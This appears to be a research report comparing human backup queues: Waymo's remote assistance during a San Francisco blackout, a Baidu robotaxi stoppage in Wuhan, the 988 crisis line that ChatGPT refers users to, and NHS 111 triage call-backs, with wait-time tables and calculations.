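By Waymo's count, 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. They had 1,593 "stoppage events", which the regulator defines as stops of at least two minutes in which a car cannot proceed without outside help.

Several accounts mistake the number of stops for the number of cars. SFCTA, the county transport authority, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) made the same mistake. Waymo had fewer cars than that in the area, so some must have stopped more than once, and the average was about 1.9 stops per car.

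Not all of these stops happened at dark signals. Waymo says the total may include cars held up by congestion, erratic drivers or an ordinary busy merge, and that only an expert review of each stop could show whether the car needed help. That is a fair reason not to treat 1,593 as the number of slow answers. But Waymo's own waiting cars caused some of the congestion, so a stop caused by traffic could still have resulted from the backlog. The figure also leaves out shorter waits, even though a car that blocks a junction for 100 seconds can seriously disrupt traffic.

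More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, so few cars were permanently stuck. But this figure doesn't measure how long they waited. A car that blocked a junction for half an hour before driving away counts the same as one that left after two minutes.

In the remaining cases, at least 63 according to SFCTA, somebody had to retrieve the car. Waymo told KQED that its roadside crews and tow trucks had made 62 retrievals and that first responders had moved two more cars. The city, however, documented at least four incidents in which first responders moved driverless cars. Some of the cars Waymo's crews collected had already parked out of the way of traffic.

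### The emergency line also failed

Police, firefighters and dispatchers can phone Waymo when one of its cars is in the way. During the blackout, callers to this line had to queue too.

Between about 3 pm and 8 pm, city dispatchers made 31 calls totaling 2 hours and 36 minutes. The calls averaged 5 minutes, but one lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold, and the other 30 averaged about 3.4 minutes. SFMTA could not separate time on hold from time spent talking, but believes the dispatchers were on hold for a large majority of the total.

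One of the calls concerned an ambulance that was dispatched at 5:14 pm and blocked on the way by a disabled Waymo car. City staff phoned Waymo at 5:28 to have the car moved and again at 5:55 to ask when a crew would arrive. The ambulance reached its destination 40 minutes late. SFMTA did not report whether the delay harmed the patient.

At 5:32 pm, the city sent firefighters to a fire near Grant Avenue and told driverless car companies to keep their vehicles away. The first crew arrived within four minutes, but a Waymo car blocked the street and delayed another crew. A dispatcher called Waymo at 5:43 and was still on hold ten minutes later.

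Waymo cars also blocked public transport in seven reported incidents and delayed one vehicle by 41 minutes. Altogether, the city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday.

SFMTA cautions that these numbers have limits. Its staff keep records to run emergency services, not to evaluate robotaxis, and they were too busy to record everything. Delays caused by Waymo are also hard to separate from those caused by the blackout itself. Calls to 911 were about 40% above average that day, and most had nothing to do with driverless cars.

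According to SFCTA, Waymo also blamed the surge in remote assistance requests for the slow answers on its emergency line. It is not clear how one queue delayed the other, but both may have needed Waymo's senior US-based team. If so, extra agents outside that team might have got the cars moving sooner but could not have answered the dispatchers' calls.

Waymo had some warning that the line was unreliable. During another emergency on 8 June 2025, city dispatchers called the line five times and spent 38 minutes on the phone without getting an effective response. Then too, the company dealt with the problem only after the mayor contacted it directly.

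### What Waymo has not disclosed

Waymo at first refused to say how many cars had stalled or when. Its representative told regulators on 9 January that the information was a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later, the company voluntarily released the numbers of cars and stops.

Waymo has not published the number of requests, how long cars waited for an answer or how many agents were working that evening. At the March hearing, its representatives also declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic. The regulator receives more detailed reports on stops, but Waymo claims they are confidential, so even the city cannot see where the cars stopped or for how long.

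This makes it impossible to say how many agents would have been enough, whether twice as many or more than ten times as many. Waymo normally has about 70 on duty, or roughly one for every 12 cars that entered the blackout area, but they also had to help cars in other cities.

Waymo's use of agents in the Philippines probably did not cause the long waits, although this is a popular explanation. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood asked how Waymo could justify relying on agents there during an emergency, and Jain replied that their location had made no difference. This is plausible, because the distance adds only a fraction of a second of network delay and the cars were waiting for minutes.

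The blackout shows that a pool of helpers can work well on ordinary days and still fail when one event affects hundreds of cars, but not how often this happens. A list of well-known cases would make failure look more common than it is, because the smaller outages in which Waymo's checks worked led to no hearings.

### Waymo's fixes

The most important change is that Waymo can now mark a region as having a blackout, and its cars use this information when they reach a dark traffic signal. Jain said the cars would then not even need to contact remote assistance, according to Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*.

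For a blackout, this is likely to help more than a modest increase in staff, but it also removes a human check. If agents almost always told cars to proceed, the check added little safety, but if they often told cars to wait, the cars now have to get those decisions right by themselves. Waymo has not published how often agents told cars to wait.

A second change is an automatic alert when questions about dark signals suddenly increase. With such an alert in December, Waymo might have suspended its service well before 5:55 pm.

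Waymo has also trained the staff who answer its emergency line, set up a system for prioritizing problems and improved its staffing for major incidents, though Cooper could not tell the supervisors how many people it had added. The fire and emergency management departments had recommended sending the city's messages about areas to avoid directly to Waymo's software, but Cooper would not commit to this. Doing so would address a different weakness, since the car on Grant Avenue was in the way despite two such messages.

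### Other mass stoppages in 2026

Waymo's cars caused another jam in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people came to watch fireworks. The Star reports that Waymo had prepared this time by sending an employee to the city's emergency centre, restricting where passengers could order cars and providing a team that could drive stuck vehicles manually.

Reports of stalled cars still began more than two hours before the show. Some ran out of battery and stayed in place for two hours because tow trucks could not get through the traffic. More than 30 became stuck in the event's only parking area, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026). Waymo said several factors had caused the problems. Faster answers from remote agents would not have recharged the batteries or cleared a path for tow trucks, and the fix for dark traffic lights did not apply.

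A stoppage in Wuhan, China, on 31 March appears to have had a more basic cause. At least 100 robotaxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the technology company Baidu, stopped on the city's roads that evening, a traffic police officer said in a video cited by Reuters (2026). Police blamed a "system failure". The Chinese news report *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (凤凰网, 2026) attributes the failure to the cars losing contact with Baidu's cloud servers, after which they stopped where they were. Other vehicles hit some of them from behind.

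If that account is right, the remote staff could not have restarted the cars no matter how many were on duty. Smith had asked after the San Francisco blackout what would happen if a power cut also took down the cars' wireless connections.

Passengers in Wuhan then had to compete for help by phone. One said the emergency button had repeatedly cut him off and he had called customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) describes another passenger who waited ten minutes in a stopped car, then pressed the button and within seconds reached a person who told him he could get out. On an elevated road, where getting out was more dangerous, one passenger was trapped for nearly two hours until traffic police came.

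Apollo Go returned to some of Wuhan's outer districts in August. As of early September, Baidu had still not published the specific cause of the failure or explained what it had changed.

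## Crisis line records

Waymo pays for its own human backup, so it could add staff to answer requests from its cars after the San Francisco blackout. When ChatGPT detects signs of suicidal thinking, it refers the user to a crisis line whose staffing OpenAI does not control. A user who contacts the line joins the same queue as everyone else.

### From ChatGPT to a counsellor

ChatGPT refers people in the United States to 988, a national crisis line, and people in the United Kingdom to Samaritans, according to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*. Elsewhere it points to an online directory of helplines. A small message such as "Help is available" can appear in response to what someone types or, in OpenAI's Atlas browser, a page they are viewing.

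OpenAI does not share ChatGPT conversations with crisis lines or take part in the user's contact with them, so a counsellor who hears from a ChatGPT user starts with no information. This protects the user's privacy, but it lengthens the orientation stage of the handover because someone who has spent an hour describing their situation to a chatbot has to start again with the counsellor.

OpenAI advises people who find a line busy to keep trying, and to try text or chat while they wait. In the United States, this is doubtful advice for anyone able to talk, because 988 takes longer to answer texts than calls, sometimes by many minutes. Waiting in both queues also creates two requests from one person.

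*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an optional feature that can alert a user's friend or relative. When software detects a possible serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT warns the user that OpenAI may notify the contact. A small team of trained OpenAI staff then reviews the case without talking to the user. If they find a serious concern, the contact receives a short message that gives no details of the chat.

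OpenAI aims to finish each review in under an hour, and the contact then has to see the message. An hour is a long time for someone in immediate danger, although ChatGPT will already have encouraged them to reach out to their contact.

OpenAI's descriptions of these features do not include how long reviews have taken or how many people contact a helpline after ChatGPT suggests one. Other companies' chatbots may work differently. 988 does publish fairly detailed records of how long people wait after they contact it.

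### The route through 988

The 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline is a network of more than 200 independent centres. A federal agency, the Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA), oversees it, and a nonprofit organisation runs the shared systems. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for the US Congress. GAO's *Suicide Prevention* (2026), published in July, covers the lifeline's records from July 2022 to September 2025.

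Someone who contacts 988 first chooses a service from a menu, such as local support, support in Spanish or the Veterans Crisis Line. For local support, the network routes calls to a centre near the caller's approximate location. It routes texts by area code, so a student who moves from Texas to Ohio and keeps the same number joins the queue in Texas. It routes chats by the zip code the person enters in a short survey.

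A call generally moves to a national backup centre if no local counsellor answers within 2 minutes. The limit for texts and chats is 5 minutes. SAMHSA officials told GAO that these limits balance the need for a quick answer against local counsellors' better knowledge of nearby clinics and mobile crisis teams. The backup has its own queue, so a transfer does not guarantee a prompt answer.

People who choose Spanish have no such overflow because the national backup centres work only in English. They stay in the queue until a Spanish-speaking counsellor is free.

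SAMHSA's *988 Lifeline Performance Metrics* measures average time to answer only from the point when a person has chosen a service. The answer rate also excludes anyone who gives up before then. These early losses may have been large, since the number of chats that reached a centre rose from 46,749 in August 2024 to 83,473 in September, around the time the lifeline shortened its survey for chats.

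### Why texts wait longer than calls

GAO found that wait times varied much less for calls than for texts and chats. The ranges below are for monthly figures over the whole audit period.

| | Calls | Texts | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to answer | 31 to 39 s | 44 s to 12 min 47 s | 27 s to 4 min 45 s |
| Answer rate | 83% to 90% | 82% to almost 100% | 70% to 99% |
| Average conversation, September 2025 | 14 min | 53 min | 30 min |
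| Share that local centres answered, September 2025 | 83% | 43% | 39% |

Calls rose by 87% over the period, but the average time to answer them never changed by more than a few seconds. The growth took more than three years, which gave centres time to hire.

A text conversation takes far more of a counsellor's time than a call. In September 2025, 988 answered about 412,000 calls and 113,000 texts. If each counsellor handled one conversation at a time, the calls would have kept about 134 counsellors busy on average and the texts about 139. The real figure for texts is probably somewhat lower, because text conversations include long pauses and some counsellors handle more than one at once.

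Fewer local centres answer texts, too. In September 2025, 12 of the 56 states and territories had no local text or chat service, and some of the others did not run theirs around the clock. When a local service is closed, its texts go to the national backup, so a texter in such a state can depend on the backup at 3 a.m. even if the state's own centres are not busy.

Where local services were open, people who got through usually did so quickly. The median state's average time to answer texts was 28 seconds, but its local counsellors answered only about 60% of them, and those in the lowest state answered about 6%. Providers in California told LAist that 65% of the state's crisis chats and texts had gone to other states in one year because California had too few counsellors.

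Local answer rates also varied between states, from about 57% to 100% in September 2025. These rates leave out calls that the national backup answered, so the lowest rate does not mean that 43% of callers reached nobody.

988 Lifeline's *In-State KPI Report July 2026* (2026) gives more recent call figures. Local centres received almost 500,000 calls that month, more than the whole network received in September 2025. They answered 86% of these calls, 5% went to the national backup, and 9% ended before anyone answered.

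Texas answered 68% of its calls, the lowest rate of any state. Its average time to answer was 49 seconds, but 19% of its callers disconnected before a counsellor picked up. These state figures cover only calls, so they do not show whether responses to texts have become faster since September 2025.

### The surge of June and July 2024

Texts to 988 rose by 42% between May and June 2024, and again in July. SAMHSA officials attributed the increase mainly to outside advertising campaigns and improvements in the text and chat systems. GAO's monthly tables show how waits changed, with September 2025 added for comparison.

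| Month | Texts routed | Text answer rate | Average text wait | Average text wait at national backup | Chats routed | Chat answer rate | Average chat wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 98,393 | 97% | 3:55 | 6:31 | 59,568 | 83% | 3:14 |
| June 2024 | 139,658 | 83% | 12:47 | 21:24 | 54,352 | 71% | 3:30 |
| July 2024 | 155,457 | 82% | 12:05 | 20:47 | 52,994 | 70% | 3:05 |
| August 2024 | 105,820 | 96% | 3:30 | 6:01 | 46,749 | 85% | 1:41 |
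| September 2025 | 119,747 | 95% | 9:08 | 16:17 | 92,936 | 77% | 4:45 |

Waits are in minutes and seconds, and those for the national backup include any time a person had already spent in a local queue.

The average wait in June was nearly 13 minutes. The national backup answered 59% of the texts that got an answer, after more than 21 minutes on average. Excluding those texts, the average wait was only about 20 seconds. How long a texter waited depended mostly on whether a counsellor outside the backup was free in the first few minutes.

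The national backup seems to have been close to its limit. Between May and June, the texts and chats sent to it rose by 28%, but the number it answered rose by less than 3%. It answered a quarter more texts and about a third fewer chats, which suggests that counsellors who could answer both had switched to texts. *988 calls are rising*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, reports that Centerstone, for example, takes about 12,000 to 13,000 texts and chats a month for the national backup.

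This would also explain why SAMHSA officials blamed the lower chat answer rate on a rise in both texts and chats, even though the number of chats that reached a centre fell by 9% in June. Perhaps more people started a chat and left during the survey. Or the extra texts may have left centres less able to answer chats.

The share of abandoned chats rose from 17% in May to 29% in June, but the average wait rose by only 16 seconds. That average excludes people who abandoned their chats, and those facing the longest waits may have been the most likely to leave.

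Predicting such a surge is hard. Since December 2023, centres have been able to compare their staffing with a call forecast that the 988 network generally updates daily. According to GAO, the network planned to add forecasts for texts and chats but had not yet done so.

From May to June, texts rose by about 41,000, or fewer than 10,000 a week. OpenAI's data suggest that more than a million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT each week, over a hundred times the weekly increase in texts. Those users live all over the world, and many who contact a helpline would call rather than text. Still, a change in how ChatGPT presents 988 could plausibly produce a surge of this size, and the lifeline's schedulers might get no warning.

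### Slow again in September 2025

Text waits returned to about 4 minutes in August 2024 and later fell below 2, but they exceeded 9 minutes in September 2025. Nearly a quarter of chats that month ended without an answer. SAMHSA officials attributed the slower service between June and September to more texts and longer conversations.

The lifeline received about 5% fewer texts and chats in September than in June, so higher demand cannot explain why the average text wait more than doubled. Longer conversations are a better explanation, since even a small increase in length can add a lot to waits when nearly all counselors are busy. But GAO gives the average length only for September, so it is unclear how much longer conversations had become. In March 2024, text conversations with 988's service for LGBTQ+ young people already lasted about 50 minutes on average, according to an archived table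 from SAMHSA.

That service closed on 17 July 2025, when its funding ran out. In June it had answered about 24,000 texts and chats, with average waits of less than 40 seconds. The closure may have contributed to the wider slowdown, because people who would have used the service then had to join the other queues, but GAO does not name it as a cause. It can't fully explain the slowdown, since text waits in August were only slightly longer than in June.

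The link with staffing is much clearer in the Spanish service. The centre with the largest share of the service's text and chat staff also left on 17 July, and another cut its hours to overnight only. The average wait for a text rose from 44 seconds in June to 10 minutes 25 seconds in September, even though the number of texts had fallen by more than a quarter. The answer rate for chats dropped from 95% to 76%.

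If Spanish conversations last as long as the lifeline's average, September's Spanish texts and chats would have kept only about two counsellors busy at a time. Officials told GAO that the service is sensitive to staffing changes because it is so small. English speakers would have moved to the national backup after 5 minutes, but Spanish speakers had no backup.

Counsellors still answered 98% of Spanish texts in September, despite the wait of over 10 minutes, while many people on chat left much sooner. Texters were more patient, perhaps because they can put the phone down and read the reply later, whereas a chat needs an open web page.

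### Faster lines

The Veterans Crisis Line, which callers reach by dialling 988 and pressing 1, is much faster. In the year to September 2025 it answered calls in an average of 8.6 seconds and texts in 27.1, according to GAO's *National Crisis and Support Hotlines* (2026). It answered 99% of more than a million calls, 98% of texts and 89% of chats.

It also reports the share of calls answered within 20 seconds, which is a more useful measure than an average. That share was 99%, against a target of 95%. The remaining 1% is more than 10,000 calls a year, and an annual figure can't show whether many of them came on the same few nights.

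A single employer runs the line and knows it has 1,149 responders. Nobody has a comparable count for 988, whose counsellors work for more than 200 centres. Nextgov's *National crisis and support hotline operations remained consistent despite staffing cuts* (2026) describes a survey in which 71% of leaders of 988 centres said their centres were understaffed.

The National Maternal Mental Health Hotline, a smaller line, received 33,720 calls and texts in the same year, or about four an hour. The Spanish service receives a similar number of texts and chats. Yet in every month, at least 89% of people who contacted the hotline waited less than 30 seconds. GAO cautions that the lines' figures may not be directly comparable, but the hotline's figures suggest that a small team can respond quickly if it has enough spare staff.

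The Veterans Crisis Line has a special unit for callers with complex needs, including abusive or disruptive callers. In 2024, it began sending more of these calls to its main line to shorten those callers' waits. *'Complex' Veterans Crisis Line Calls Passed Off to Undertrained Responders* (2025) reports that an earlier GAO audit found most main-line responders lacked the right training. A call answered quickly by one of them would still be a success if judged by average time to answer.

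Responders who handle several texts or chats at once may also answer sooner but give each person less attention. At the Veterans Crisis Line, responders handled 5% of texts and 7% of chats alongside other conversations. The line has since introduced training for these situations and a way for responders to alert a supervisor, according to GAO.

### What monthly figures can hide

A monthly average can hide long waits on a single evening. If 1,000 people who called 988 on one evening in September 2025 had each waited ten minutes, the month's average wait for calls would have risen by less than 2 seconds. GAO's August briefing describes the national hotlines' operations as "relatively consistent" in 2025. That is fair for 988's calls, but nobody could rule out an evening like this from the monthly data.

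Some callers wait much longer than average, even in an ordinary month. In September 2025, about one answered call in 20 went to the national backup. Those callers waited nearly two and a half minutes, including their time in the local queue, compared with an average of 34 seconds for all calls. SAMHSA officials told GAO that about one contact in 100,000 had a recorded wait of more than four hours, occasionally because of a fault at a telephone company.

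Organisations also measure waits differently. Centerstone reported an average answer speed of 12 seconds across its calls, texts and chats in 2025, while texts to the national backup waited several minutes in most months of that year. Both figures could be right, since much of Centerstone's work is local and it may start timing only when a contact reaches it. GAO notes that states' own records often differ from the network's for similar reasons.

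Abandoned contacts are harder to interpret. Some people decide they no longer want help at that moment, and technical faults cut others off. One state told GAO that a few individuals call hundreds of times a week and often hang up until they reach a particular staff member. The roughly 48,000 calls that ended unanswered in September 2025 therefore do not represent 48,000 people who wanted help and could not get it.

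These explanations fit the 2024 surge much less well. If texters in June and July had given up at the same rate as in May, they would have abandoned about 9,300 texts. The actual number was almost 51,000. Faults or changes of mind would have had to become several times more common just as waits tripled, so long waits were probably the main cause. Some people may have texted more than once, so the number of people affected may be lower than 51,000.

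The public gets only monthly totals for 988, which combine all hours and days. Hourly figures would show much more, and 988 probably already has the data to produce them. GAO reports that the network's systems collect data continuously and that states and centres can see near real-time figures on answer rates and waits.

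## Telehealth triage records

People who phone a medical advice line often first reach someone who decides whether they need a clinician, unlike 988 callers, who reach the counsellor who will help them. Sorting patients by urgency is called triage, and a call handler with a script, a website or an AI model can do it. Harder cases then pass to a nurse, doctor or other clinician, who often has to call back, so the patient may wait twice.

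The main public record comes from NHS 111, England's telephone line for urgent medical problems that are not emergencies. The line received 19.9 million calls in the year to March 2026, according to NHS England's *NHS 111 and Integrated Urgent Care 2025/26* (2026). Calls were answered in an average of 54 seconds, and callers abandoned about 3% of calls. Clinicians or clinical advisers assessed 45% of triaged calls.

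### From the call handler to the clinician

The first person a caller speaks to usually has no clinical training. This call handler works through questions in NHS Pathways, software that recommends a type of care and a time limit, such as contacting a GP within 6 hours. Sexton, Atherton and colleagues report in *Clinician-led secondary triage in England's urgent care delivery* that most other countries have a clinician assess callers directly.

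If the patient needs a clinician, the handler can put the call straight through or arrange a call-back. The delay therefore has four parts:

total delay = wait for a call handler + first assessment + wait for a clinician + second assessment

The 54-second average covers only the first part, and the third can be far longer even when everything goes to plan. NHS England's *Integrated urgent care key performance indicators 2025/26* classes patients as needing a clinician "immediately" if they should speak to one within 20 minutes, which is 22 times the average time to answer. If a clinician takes an hour to call back, answering in 10 seconds instead of 54 barely shortens the total wait.

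### How quickly call handlers answer

NHS England's standards require an average time to answer of no more than 20 seconds, an abandonment rate of no more than 3%, and a wait of no more than 2 minutes for 95% of answered callers. The third standard is unusually useful because it limits the share of long waits, as Wintersberger and colleagues wanted for drivers.

Only 2 of 19 providers met the first standard in 2024/25, according to *The state of health care and adult social care in England 2024/25*, a report by the Care Quality Commission, which regulates health services. The national average still fell to 1 minute, from almost 3 minutes the year before.

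NHS England also publishes monthly figures:

| Month | Calls a day | Average time to answer | Answered within 60 s | Abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | 57,000 | 388 s | 44.4% | 15.0% |
| December 2022 | 94,800 | 1,496 s | 20.5% | 40.7% |
| December 2025 (provisional) | 61,000 | 84 s | 76.0% | 4.8% |
| February 2026 | 54,100 | 67 s | 80.1% | 3.8% |
| March 2026 | 54,100 | 80 s | 78.1% | 4.2% |
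| April 2026 | 55,300 | 64 s | 83.0% | 3.1% |
| May 2026 | 56,600 | 64 s | 79.8% | 3.4% |
| June 2026 | 54,900 | 81 s | 75.0% | 4.6% |
| July 2026 (provisional) | 53,000 | 80 s | 76.0% | 4.6% |

The number of calls explains little of the variation in waiting times during 2026. NHS England's *Integrated Urgent Care, England Aggregate Data Collection, June 2026* (2026) shows that the service received fewer calls a day in June than in May, but callers waited 17 seconds longer on average. Waits also grew between February and March, when the daily number of calls stayed the same (NHS England, 2026). Perhaps fewer handlers were on duty, calls took longer or more of them came at busy times of day, but monthly totals don't show which of these happened.

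The average can also stay the same while service gets worse for some callers. It was 64 seconds in both April and May, but NHS England's *Integrated Urgent Care, England Aggregate Data Collection, May 2026* (2026) shows that the share of calls answered within a minute fell by about 3 percentage points.

In June, handlers answered three-quarters of calls within a minute. The average wait was 81 seconds, so the other quarter of callers must have waited at least 2 minutes 24 seconds on average. If the faster calls were answered in an average of 10 seconds, the slower ones took nearly 5 minutes. Handlers answered only slightly faster in July, according to NHS England's *Integrated Urgent Care Aggregate Data Collection (provisional)* (2026).

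National figures can also hide large differences between providers. Between April and December 2021, callers to the North East Ambulance Service abandoned 41.9% of calls, compared with 5.2% in Lincolnshire. Patient Safety Learning's *111 callers eight times more likely to abandon calls in some areas* summarises the Health Service Journal investigation that reported these figures.

Answering calls relatively quickly takes a surprisingly large staff. Yorkshire Ambulance Service (2026) reported that it answered 111 calls in an average of 39 seconds in 2025/26. Its new contract pays £27.3 million a year, or roughly £15 a call, for about 900 staff to take about 4,900 calls a day. That is only five or six calls a day per employee, but the line is open around the clock, staff have days off and some of them presumably do other work.

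Judging by its annual totals, NHS 111 received about 700,000 calls in 2025/26 that were neither answered nor abandoned. Many may have ended in the automated menu. According to Nuffield Trust's *NHS 111* (2025), the NHS counts a call as answered only if a human picks up, so the total for answered calls would exclude callers who got what they needed from a recorded message.

### The overload of December 2022

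In December 2022, callers who got through had waited almost 25 minutes on average. Calls had risen by two-thirds in a month. NHS England's *Integrated Urgent Care, England Aggregate Data Collection, December 2022* (2023) reports that providers attributed much of the rise to winter pressures, including public concern about Group A streptococcus infections.

Even 25 minutes understates the wait for most of these callers. Handlers answered about a fifth of the calls within a minute, so the rest must have taken at least 31 minutes on average.

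Handlers answered about 1.6 million calls that month, according to Nuffield Trust, or roughly 51,000 a day. They answered almost exactly the same number a day in 2025/26, when the average wait was under a minute. Waits were longer that month because more people were trying to get through.

The service had no spare capacity even before the spike. The average time to answer was at least 3 minutes in every month from February 2022 to January 2023, according to a parliamentary answer published on Parallel Parliament.

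Demand was also higher than the official call count. NHS 111 had played a national "busy" message almost constantly since June 2021, and about 10% of callers hung up on hearing it, before reaching a provider. NHS England does not count these calls. If the same share hung up in December, the true total was about 330,000 calls higher.

The line was similarly overloaded in March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, when it received just under 3 million calls and handlers answered only 1.4 million. According to Nuffield Trust, the NHS responded with an online service and money for more call handlers. That extra capacity evidently did not prevent the failure of December 2022.

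In early 2023, the NHS set up two national services that took calls from local providers at busy times. One handled requests for repeat prescriptions, which freed local handlers for other patients. Both had closed by mid-February 2025.

In December 2025, the line received more calls a day than in November 2022, but the average wait was less than a quarter as long, according to NHS England's *Integrated Urgent Care Aggregate Data Collection (provisional)*. This is not evidence that the line could cope with another spike like December 2022, when it received about 50% more calls than in December 2025. The figures are also incomplete because one provider, BrisDoc, submitted no data for the week ending 28 December.

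### How long patients wait for a clinician

Patients who need a clinician urgently have usually waited longer than the standard allows. CQC found that clinicians made only 31% of these call-backs within 20 minutes in 2023/24, against a standard of 90%. The figure doesn't show how late the rest were, because a call-back after 21 minutes counts the same as one after five hours.

The wait for a call to be answered and the wait for a clinician to call back do not necessarily improve together. Between 2023/24 and 2024/25, the average time to answer fell by about two-thirds, but CQC found only a slight improvement in urgent call-back times. More call handlers can shorten the wait for an answer without adding clinicians to make the call-backs. They may also lengthen the wait for a call-back, because callers who would previously have hung up now get through and join that queue.

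Older figures are hard to compare with newer ones because they use a 10-minute limit instead of a 20-minute one. In November 2020, call handlers offered call-backs for 18.9% of answered calls, and 30.8% of call-backs came within 10 minutes, according to NHS England (2020). Response times may have changed since then even though the percentages are similar.

The current standard could make urgent delays harder to see. NHS England's *Integrated urgent care* standards for 2023/24 had two separate measures of call-backs. The current version combines patients who need a clinician within 20 minutes with those who can wait longer, and telephone patients with online ones:

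on-time share = all patients who reached a clinician in time ÷ all patients who needed one

Suppose 1,000 patients have a 20-minute limit and 9,000 have a longer one. If clinicians reach 31% of the first group and 97% of the second in time, the combined figure is 90.4%. The provider meets the standard, although 690 of its 1,000 most urgent patients waited more than 20 minutes.

Providers still have to report the two groups separately, so their underlying data can show the problem if it is complete, but sometimes it isn't. NHS England's *IUCADC Data Quality Statement February 2024* (2024) records that one supplier left out all its data on online call-backs because of quality problems. NHS England planned to set up an expert group on clinical call-backs during 2026, so the measure may change again.

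The share of triaged calls that clinicians assessed fell from 53% in 2019/20 to 44% in 2023/24, according to CQC, when the standard was at least 50%. The current list of standards doesn't set a minimum for this share. It requires clinicians to review at least 95% of calls that the first assessment marks for a less urgent ambulance, and at least 80% of a wider group that includes patients the assessment would send to an emergency treatment centre.

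These reviews can correct a first assessment that was too cautious, which keeps ambulances free for people who need them. They help much less when a patient's condition was more urgent than first assessed.

Some patients then join another queue. CQC inspectors found that callers had abandoned 41% of calls to the crisis and home treatment teams at Pennine Care, a mental health trust, according to Business Manchester's *More than 40 per cent of ‘urgent’ 111 calls missed* (2026).

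### What clinicians change when they take over

The wait for a clinician matters most if the first assessment is often wrong. Sexton and colleagues examined almost 290,000 calls that nurses at four English providers handled between April 2019 and October 2020. For about 99,000 of these calls, they could compare the nurse's decision with the urgency assigned by the call handler's software.

The nurses lowered the urgency of 74% of these calls and raised it for 12%. Of the patients the software marked for care within an hour, the nurses downgraded 92% and decided that 17% needed only self-care or had no urgent problem. But they decided that 9% of patients marked for care within 24 hours needed it within 2 hours or were emergencies.

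The first assessment put 71% of patients in the groups needing care within 1 or 2 hours, while the nurses thought only about 20% needed care that soon. So much caution weakens the priority queue, because urgent patients gain little from priority when most of the queue has it too.

Patients whose urgency the nurses raised are the most exposed to a slow call-back, because they had been waiting under a time limit that was too long. Nurses were most likely to raise the urgency of patients with chest pain or breathlessness. If nurses' decisions in the study were typical, clinicians would have raised the urgency of about 2,600 patients a day in 2025/26.

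Upgrades were also most likely on Saturdays, possibly because most GP surgeries are closed and sicker people phone NHS 111 instead. A provider with fewer clinicians on Saturdays would be short of them when the first assessment was least reliable. The study did not measure how long patients waited, so it cannot show whether such shortages occurred.

The nurses all used the same software, but some changed a patient's urgency far more readily than others. Even with the most extreme 5% of nurses excluded, the odds of an upgrade differed about fivefold between the two ends of the range. Sexton and colleagues had no information on what happened to the patients afterwards, so they could not tell whether the nurses' changes were right, which nurses made better decisions, or whether the two-step system was safe.

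### Websites and AI as the first step

Patients who use the NHS 111 website answer questions without first waiting for a call handler, and some can then accept a call-back from a clinician. An AI model could ask the questions in conversation, but its instant reply would not count as an answer under the NHS definition because no human has picked up.

The wait for a clinician then depends heavily on how often the software escalates a case. Suppose an AI model handled all of NHS 111's triage, and an update made it slightly more cautious, so that it referred 50% of patients to clinicians instead of 45%. Even if the number of calls and the severity of patients' conditions stayed the same, clinicians would receive about 2,400 more cases a day, or 11% more work. If they had previously been busy 90% of the time, they would now be busy all the time.

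An update that made the model less cautious would shorten the queue, but some of the patients no longer in it might need a clinician. NHS England's call-back measure would not show this, because it includes only online patients who were offered a call-back and accepted it. To find such mistakes, a service would have to follow up patients it did not escalate, or have clinicians review a random sample of their cases.

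A company that advertises 24-hour AI consultations does not necessarily have a clinician available at all hours, since a model can take a patient's history at 3 a.m. with no clinician on duty. A useful record would give the escalation rate, the time until a clinician responds and the hours when one is available. Ideally, it would also give the slowest response times for urgent patients.

NHS 111's main statistics cannot replace such a record because they exclude online contacts unless otherwise stated. The 54-second average and the 3% abandonment rate therefore do not cover patients who start on the website.

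### Whether delay harms patients

A long wait could harm someone. CQC points out that people may give up without getting advice, go to a service that cannot treat them, or not seek treatment at all. NHS England describes abandoned calls as an "unquantifiable clinical risk", because nobody has found out what the caller needed.

In December 2022, callers abandoned more than a million calls, and handlers referred 9.2% of triaged calls to the ambulance service. As a rough estimate, if the abandoned calls had been as serious as the triaged ones, more than 90,000 of them would have led to an ambulance referral.

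The real number was probably lower. Many people must have rung again or dialled 999 instead, and the surge seems to have brought in callers who were less ill than usual, since the share referred to ambulances had fallen from 10.7% in November. Very sick people may also have been more willing to hold. These figures don't measure how many people came to harm.

Even a rise in deaths that month would be weak evidence that long waits in the telephone queue caused them. According to the Nuffield Trust, ambulance services and emergency departments also had some of their worst results on record. A patient who died after a long wait on the phone might have waited just as long for an ambulance, and the infections that made people call could have been fatal anyway.

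Inspections can show that patients are in danger without showing that anyone was injured. In 2016, the chief inspector of hospitals found that one provider's 111 patients were at risk of harm because too many urgent callers were not assessed in time. Pulse reported that people with less urgent problems might wait all day for a call-back.

Coroners' reports provide stronger evidence in individual cases because a coroner examines how one person died. Hannah Royle's parents called NHS 111 twice. In Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Hannah Royle Prevention of future deaths report* (2021), the coroner found that the service's failure to triage her properly led to an avoidable delay in resuscitating her, which resulted in a cardio-respiratory arrest.

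The delay came from the call handlers' mistakes, not from a queue. They had not followed the algorithm correctly or taken into account Royle's disabilities and inability to speak. They needed to be more accurate rather than faster, as did the remote agent who gave a Waymo car the wrong answer about a school bus.

Thomas Mallinson, 79, went four days without effective treatment before he died in a Carlisle hospital. According to Patient Safety Learning, his wife phoned their GP practice the day after he fell ill, and the practice told her that it had no appointments and to call 111. The coroner concluded that an "over-complex" health system had played a major role in his death.

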